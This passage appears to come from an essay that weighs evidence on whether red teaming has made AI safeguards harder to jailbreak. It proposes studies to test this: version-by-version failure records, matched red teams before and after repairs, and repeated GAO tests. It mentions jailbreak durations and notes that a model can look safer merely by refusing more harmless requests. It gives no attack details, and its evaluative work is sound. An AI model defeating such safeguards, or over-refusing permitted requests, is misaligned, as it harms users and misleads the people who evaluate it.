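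On balance, there is stronger evidence that some safeguards have become harder to break than that sign-offs misled anyone about these products. The evidence of improvement is best for the two strongest models and for attacks that others have already described. There is much less evidence about expert attackers, and almost none about dangers that developers seldom test for. Both claims can be true. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break is much better than one that takes ten minutes, but its developer would still be wrong to think that nobody can break it.

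### A record that could decide between them

To test the first view, researchers would need to track the same safeguards from the last test before release through any later failures. For each version on sale, they would record the subjects testers covered, the hours of testing and the worst jailbreak still open. Outsiders would then add the date and severity of each later failure, using the original testers' definition of failure.

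Comparing a few dozen versions might reveal a pattern. If versions with good results later failed as often and as badly as those with poor ones, buyers would have learned very little from the tests, and critics would have strong evidence of false assurance. If good results were usually followed by fewer and milder failures, a sign-off would be informative, even though some approved models would still fail. The researchers would have to count failures per hour of searching, because a popular model attracts more attackers than an obscure one.

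Such a record would not show that red teaming caused any improvement. To test this, a developer could hire two equally skilled teams and keep their methods secret from its own engineers. One team would attack the model before a round of red teaming and repairs, and the other would attack it afterwards. If the first team needed 5 hours to break the model and the second needed 20, the repairs probably made it harder to break in general. If the second team also needed 5, the engineers had only blocked the attacks they knew about. The developer would need to repeat the test over several rounds, since two teams are never perfectly matched. It would also need to measure false positives each time, since a model can become harder to break just by refusing more harmless requests.

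Some of this testing would be fairly easy to arrange. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its models at different stages of development, so they could already run the same test at each stage. FAR.AI could try the attacks it held back in July on the newer models, since the developers have had no chance to prepare for those attacks.

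GAO could also repeat its own tests, perhaps at the request of Hassan's committee. Testing both scenarios five times on each of the four platforms would mean 40 runs. At up to 12 hours each, they would take one investigator at most 480 hours, or about 12 working weeks. GAO could also give a second group the same scenarios and only a search engine, ask the experts to grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them, and publish which version of each model it tested. It could do all of this without revealing its prompts.
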